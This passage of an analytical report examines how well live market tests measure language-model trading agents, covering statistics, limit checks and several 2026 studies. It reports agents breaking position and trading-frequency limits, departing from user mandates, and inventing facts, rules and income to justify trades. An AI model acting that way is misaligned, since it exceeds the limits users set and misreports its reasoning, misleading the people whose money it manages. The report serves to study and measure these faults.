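If a model moves into cash just before a 5% fall, its real account avoids the loss, but the delayed account is still invested and takes it. A negative Δ therefore suggests that the newer decisions were useful.

Yu and colleagues tested delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days and concluded that the models didn't trade randomly. They based this on a drop in returns of about 2 percentage points on Polymarket and smaller effects in stocks, where a two-day delay added about 0.03 points but longer delays reduced returns.

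A drop in return doesn't necessarily show skill, because the formula leaves out more days as the delay grows. With a 16-day delay, it covers only 18 of the 50 days, but CR(0) covers all 50. The models earned 3.6% in stocks on average. An account that earned this at a steady rate and never changed its holdings would have made only 1.3% in 18 days, so its Δ would be −2.3 points.

On Polymarket, the average model lost 22%, so leaving out days should have made the delayed returns look better. The reported drop could mean that newer holdings did better than older ones, or that the actual calculation differed from the published formula. Comparing both versions over the same days would resolve this.

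Even a fair version would show only that the timing of decisions mattered. A simple rule that buys whatever rose yesterday would also earn less if delayed, provided prices tend to keep moving in the same direction. An investor who sensibly buys and holds would have a Δ of zero, the same as a random trader's average. A model can also lose money with new holdings and lose even more with old ones, as the Polymarket results suggest. Wang's comparison with randomly chosen stocks is a more direct test of whether a model picks well.

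### Whether static scores predict process better than profit

AStockArena allows a rough check because it includes five pairs of models from the same developer in which general rankings place one model clearly above the other. The table shows how often each model's trading points had at least one problem.

| Higher-ranked model | Points with problems | Lower-ranked model | Points with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
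| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 59.3% | Qwen3 235B | 85.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 76.7% | GLM 4.7 Flash | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.7% | DeepSeek V3.1 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.2% |

The higher-ranked model had fewer problems in three of the five pairs, and chance alone would produce a result at least that strong half the time. The gaps were larger in those three pairs than in the other two, but a test that accounts for their size still gives a probability of about one in six, which is weak evidence.

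LiveMACEBench suggests that whether static rankings predict decisions under uncertainty depends on which part of the process is scored. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both near the top of general rankings in early 2026. On LiveMACEBench, GPT-5.4 came first in tool use but fourth of five in following rules. Gemini came first in following rules but last in using memory. No static ranking could predict all of these orders well. In KellyBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 led on the expert rubric, and Gemini came last.

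We should expect static scores to correlate more strongly with process scores than with returns because process scores are more reliable. Suppose the true correlation with each is 0.5. If process scores have a reliability of 0.9 and returns have the 0.37 estimated earlier for LiveTradeBench's stock test, the expected observed correlations are 0.47 with process scores and 0.30 with returns. A stronger correlation with process scores would therefore not show that static tests measure good decisions better than they measure the ability to make money.

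Shared preferences could also inflate the link. If Arena's voters and a model judge both like long, confident answers, a model that writes them will do well on both measures. Scoring by programs or by human experts who check facts would reduce this risk.

A good study would collect static scores, process scores and returns for the same models, with repeated runs in several harnesses and over at least two separate periods. Given the figures above, it would need about 33 models for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between static and process scores, and more than 80 for the same chance of detecting the correlation between static scores and returns. Showing that one correlation is larger than the other would take almost 400 models. A more practical approach would be to test in many markets and periods, which would make the returns more reliable, and to check whether process scores from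 one period predict heavy losses in the next.

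## Which capability claims a live market test can check

A live trading test can be good evidence for one claim about a model and almost no evidence for another. People commonly use these tests to claim that a model beats the market, that higher-ranked models trade better than lower-ranked ones, or that a model stays within stated limits over weeks of changing conditions.

| Claim | What would refute it | Data needed |
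|---|---|---|
| The model beats the market by a stated margin | A confidence interval for its skill return that lies entirely below the margin | About 31 years if the margin implies an information ratio of 0.5 |
| Higher-ranked models trade better | A confidence interval for the correlation between rank and trading results that lies below the smallest useful value | About 85 models to rule out a correlation of 0.3, and more if results are noisy |
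| The model keeps to its limits | One verified violation if the claim is "never", otherwise more violations than the claimed rate allows | About a month at six decisions a day to rule out a rate of 2% |

### Claims about profit

A bad month rarely refutes a claim to beat the market. A strategy with a true information ratio of 0.5 would trail the market in about 44% of months and 31% of years. A short test can refute only extravagant claims. If a seller promises to beat the index by 50 percentage points a year, and the account's returns relative to the index have a volatility of 10%, the promise implies an information ratio of 5. About 16 weeks of ordinary results would be enough to reject it.

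Checking whether one particular model ranks above another in a live market usually takes years. Checking a claim about how models rank in general requires many models, and the 21 in LiveTradeBench were too few.

Replaying saved decisions makes comparisons fairer because every model faces the same situations. Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models 416 decisions saved from seven days of trading. On average, all three fell about 2.6% short of the best trade available in hindsight, and their averages differed by only 0.01 percentage points. This doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because all three did about as well as chance when they had to pick a trade, which left little skill to compare.

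The models differed in consistency. Each model was given 280 cases in which it had to trade, with each case repeated three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in 90–95%. Consistency doesn't depend on later price movements, so it can distinguish models even when profits can't.

### A month of keeping to limits

A program can check at every decision whether a model has kept to its limits, so one month at six decisions a day gives 180 checks.

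If a model breaks its limits in a fraction p of decisions, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no violations in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 180 decisions, the upper limit on the true violation rate is about 1.7%. The next table shows how likely a month is to reveal a violation at different true rates.

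| True violation rate | Expected violations in 180 decisions | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 2% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 16% |

A month is therefore long enough to catch a model that often breaks its limits, but not one that rarely does. Lowering the upper limit on the violation rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions without a violation, or 500 days at the same pace. If a model is claimed to break its limits in at most 1% of decisions, five violations in 180 would be strong evidence against that claim.

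A month of live market testing is enough to check whether a model's decisions stay within set limits, because later price movements don't affect whether a decision broke a limit. Checking a claim about profit can take decades.

### When violations come in clusters

The limit of 1.7% assumes that violations are independent. But one mistake can put an account over its position limit for many decisions in a row, because an oversized position stays oversized until somebody sells it.

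*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports on four agents that were each allowed up to five open positions. The agents kept to this limit in 23 of 24 runs over six and a half months. In the other run, one agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days. Checking six times a day would count this as 168 violations, although a single error may have caused them all. Counting by run gives one failure in 24, for which the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 18%.

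The right unit depends on how long the causes of violations last:

| Independent unit | Units in a month | 95% upper limit if none has a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 180 | 1.7% of decisions |
| Day | 30 | 9.5% of days |
| Week | 4 | 53% of weeks |

Barton and colleagues use the market day as their unit of analysis. They found that treating positions as independent made their confidence intervals for returns about 2.5 times too narrow, as if they had counted each piece of data about six times. If violations cluster to a similar degree, a month without violations supports the 9.5% limit better than the 1.7% limit.

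Even so, a month of data can be enough to detect frequent violations of hard limits. *LiveMACE* reports that models in LiveMACEBench broke a hard limit in 11% to 39% of decisions, and that most violations by the two worst models involved the cap on a single asset. If a month contains only 30 independent observations, the 95% interval for Qwen3-Max's 39% rate is still about 24% to 56%. Returns did not reveal these violations, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both earned about 5.7% but broke limits in 12% and 32% of decisions, respectively.

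A clean record is weak evidence that a model follows a rule if the model had few chances to break it. GPT-5.1 made no trades in the test by Liu and colleagues, so it could not have placed an oversized order. Market conditions also affect how much a clean record shows. The agents that Naja and colleagues followed traded over 208 days, but only 34 of those days had high volatility.

The software may also have enforced the limit for the model. Naja and colleagues report that 97.5% of the agents' gross losses fell within the exit levels set when each position opened. But the software executed those exits, so the figure mainly measures how the software performed. A configuration change switched off the automatic exits from 13 to 25 August. To test the model, an evaluator should therefore record the orders it tries to place, including those the software rejects. Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra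 AI, which sells trading agents, so they have an interest in showing that its agents are disciplined.

### Six months of two trading fleets

The September 2026 record by Barton and colleagues is the broadest account of how trading agents behave after many decisions. It covers the 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency and 69 days of DXAP, a platform where users had set up more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures. Most DXAP accounts held simulated money. The record runs from February to August, with a gap of almost 12 weeks between the two periods.

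DXAP agents ignored volatility when they chose how much to borrow. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much prices had been moving when each position opened:

| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
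| 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Liquidated positions are those the exchange closed because of losses. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile one. With five times leverage, a move of that size against the trader would lose about 8% of the stake in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile one.

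A single decision would not have revealed this pattern, because five times leverage can be reasonable for a calm asset. The finding describes the models and their harness together, because each step up on the user's risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4, and agents closely followed any leverage that users named in their instructions.

The record also shows that agents could state a risk without changing their orders. Barton and colleagues tried requiring agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, but their position sizes didn't change. Positions with the statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The statement probably didn't cause the higher rate, since agents may have been more likely to write it when taking larger risks. An agent could get full marks for the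 same calculation on an exam, and the score wouldn't show that the calculation had no effect on its orders.

In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the orders meant to limit losses. When such orders were in place, agents followed their plans in all 131 exits that Barton and colleagues examined.

Agents also acted on false information. In the 21-day event, invented content appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, but in 41–54% of decisions not to trade throughout. Some DXAP agents reported income from payments that the simulation never made. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Although a test of single answers can catch an invented fact, it can't show whether an agent keeps relying on that fact for weeks.

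During the event, agents on the lowest trading-activity setting traded in only 4.0% of decisions, even when their written instructions urged them to trade. In DXAP, agents routinely followed their written instructions over a similar limit on trading frequency, and traded far more often than it allowed.

Barton and colleagues have a stake in these results because they belong to DX Research Group, which built and runs both systems and plans to train models on the data. Only summary figures are public for DXAP, because the raw data identify users. The authors report unflattering results, including a loss of $217,000 over seven weeks and three findings they retracted, so they don't seem to have hidden poor performance. But their main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, supports the kind of work their company does, so outside researchers should check it.

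### Fixed questions and manipulated markets in one benchmark

*TraderBench* allows a direct comparison between answering fixed questions and trading, because the same 12 models do both with the same tools. Two of its four sections contain finance questions, one requiring models to look up information and the other giving them everything they need. A third section tests options calculations and strategy. In the fourth, models trade cryptocurrency on past prices, and their score combines return, Sharpe ratio, win rate and maximum drawdown.

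The trading section has four versions. The first uses the original prices. The second adds random noise and sudden jumps in trading volume, and the third also adds false breakouts, in which a price seems to start a trend and then reverses. The fourth adds misleading signals for common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 35 in every version. *TraderBench* suggests that they followed a fixed strategy, such as rarely trading. If so, manipulation didn't lower their scores because they weren't responding to the market. Gemma3-27B had the highest score on the original prices, 62.7, but scored only 34.2 with added noise and 55.2 with the misleading signals, which were supposed to be the hardest test. Each model had a single run, and the section has only six tasks, so luck may explain this pattern.

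The rank correlation between a model's average on the two question sections and its trading score, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.68. Excluding Gemma3-27B raises the correlation to 0.53. The benchmark therefore can't show whether performance on finance questions predicts trading performance, but more runs and more trading tasks would make the comparison useful.

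The question scores depend on which model marks the answers. When three language models marked the same GPT-5.2 answers, the average for questions that required looking up information ranged from 49 to 78 out of 100. The trading score changed by only 0.3 points, because it is calculated by a formula.

### Whether a cheaper test would find the same faults

Detecting many of the faults seen in long-running tests doesn't require real money. Most of the evidence on position sizes comes from simulated DXAP accounts, and a replay could also show whether a model borrows less when prices become more volatile. Some faults can be detected without a market. Models in *TraderBench* scored 80 to 93 on the profits and losses of options positions but only 18 to 53 on how sensitive those positions were to price changes, time and volatility. A set of fixed questions would reveal the same weakness.

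Before the 21-day event, Barton and colleagues ran simulations with about 2,000 agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations. Agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with trading rules that didn't exist. After changes to the prompt, the figure fell to 3%. In these tests, agents also misread how the event would work. When one token was about to be eliminated, they placed 4,938 orders to sell it in three hours, although holders were due compensation that could be worth more than the sale.

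Invention was still common in the live event despite these tests. The measures differ, so the figures don't show whether the prompt changes stopped working or the tests had missed other kinds of invention.

An artificial market can also show when models depart from their instructions. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models trade one invented asset for 200 days, with five seeds per setting. Each agent had a mandate, such as preserving capital or pursuing growth, which the researchers translated into a target share of cash. In a flat market, agents missed their targets by an average of 39 percentage points. Repeating the mandate in every daily prompt reduced the average miss to 34 points. The reminder helped 17 of the 18 models when they were told to preserve capital, but only two when they were told to pursue growth.

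Safder and colleagues conclude that instructions lose their influence as market information accumulates, but their results show more clearly that agents departed from their mandates than why. In a simulated crash, the gap in maximum drawdown between agents with and without reminders grew 4.4 times from the first quarter of the test to the last. But maximum drawdown can never shrink during a test, so a constant difference in how much stock the agents held could also produce a widening gap. According to the published description, the agents without reminders saw only their instructions and the current day's information, so they had no growing history that could weaken the mandate's influence.

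Live systems add faults that a simple simulation would miss, such as the missing protective orders in DXAP and the disabled exits at Hygentra. These are failures of a whole product, so they matter to someone about to hand over money but provide little evidence about which model is more capable.

None of these studies ran the same agents in both a simulation and a live market to check for faults listed in advance. Qu and Chen came closest. They found a mismatch between agents' analysis and portfolios in a replay as well as in a live market, so detecting at least this fault may not require a live market.

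### Whether a market score adds to static scores

A live test would be more valuable if adding its results to static scores improved predictions of performance on another real task, such as running a long software project. The trading tests from LiveTradeBench to LiveMACEBench can't show whether this happens, because they don't measure the same models on another task of that kind.

*TraderBench* allows a rough check because it also includes GDPval's professional tasks. Scores on the questions that require looking up information account for about 38% of the variation in models' professional scores. Adding the cryptocurrency trading score raises this to only about 39%. But the comparison covers only 12 models, the trading score is noisy, and each professional task is separate, so the result is weak evidence about work that unfolds over weeks.

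Returns would probably be a poor choice for a larger study. Suppose static scores correlate at 0.5 with results in the other task, and returns correlate at 0.3 with both. Static scores alone would account for 25% of the variation, and adding returns would raise this to 27.5%. An evaluator would need more than 230 models for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. About 42 models would be enough if a score for keeping to limits correlated at 0.5 with the other task and 0.3 with static scores, but nobody yet knows whether its correlation with the other task is that high.

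### A protocol for a validation study

A useful validation study would focus on behavior that a month can measure and treat profit as a secondary result. One possible design is:

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Models with higher static scores break stated limits less often |
| Secondary claims | They avoid heavy losses more often and earn higher skill returns |
| Models | 40 from at least eight developers, half of them released within the same six months |
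| Runs | Five copies of each model in each of two harnesses, with staggered start times |
| Length | Two separate live months at six decisions a day |
| Extra conditions | Disguised replays of a crash, a rally and a flat market, with some manipulated prices |
| Baselines | Cash, an index fund with matched market exposure, random trades with matched turnover, and one model entered twice |
| Process scores | Attempted violations, position size relative to volatility, agreement between plan and order, and invented facts |
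| Other task | One long task unrelated to finance |

Before the first trade, the researchers would publish the static scores, the exact limits, the formulas and the rules for excluding failed runs. They would also state the smallest correlation they would consider useful and when they would analyze the results. Barton and colleagues saw a p-value move from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.028 as data arrived, so choosing when to stop could have supported either conclusion.

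Forty models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43. If the observed correlation were zero, its 95% interval would run from −0.31 to 0.31, so the study could rule out a strong link but not a weak one. The five copies of each model would make its score more reliable, but the sample size would still be 40. Buyers choose among models of similar age, so including many of these would show whether the ranking helps with that choice or only separates old models from new ones.

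Entering one model twice would show how large a gap can arise without any difference in ability. In DXAP, accounts with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart, so Barton and colleagues treat smaller gaps as noise. Researchers running the test would calculate violation rates by market day and count only decisions where the model could have broken the limit. Graders who score plans or flag invented facts wouldn't see later prices or the models' names.

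To test whether the cheaper replays are good enough, the researchers would run them first and record which faults they expect from each model in the live months. If those predictions were nearly always right, later evaluators could use replays to check behavior and save live tests for faults in complete products. The researchers would run the other task last and analyze the results twice, once with static scores alone and once with the market scores added.

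The two live months would involve 144,000 decisions. At the prices Barton and colleagues paid, these would cost about $3,000 if every model were as cheap as Qwen3.7-Plus and about $70,000 if every model were as expensive as Claude Fable 5.
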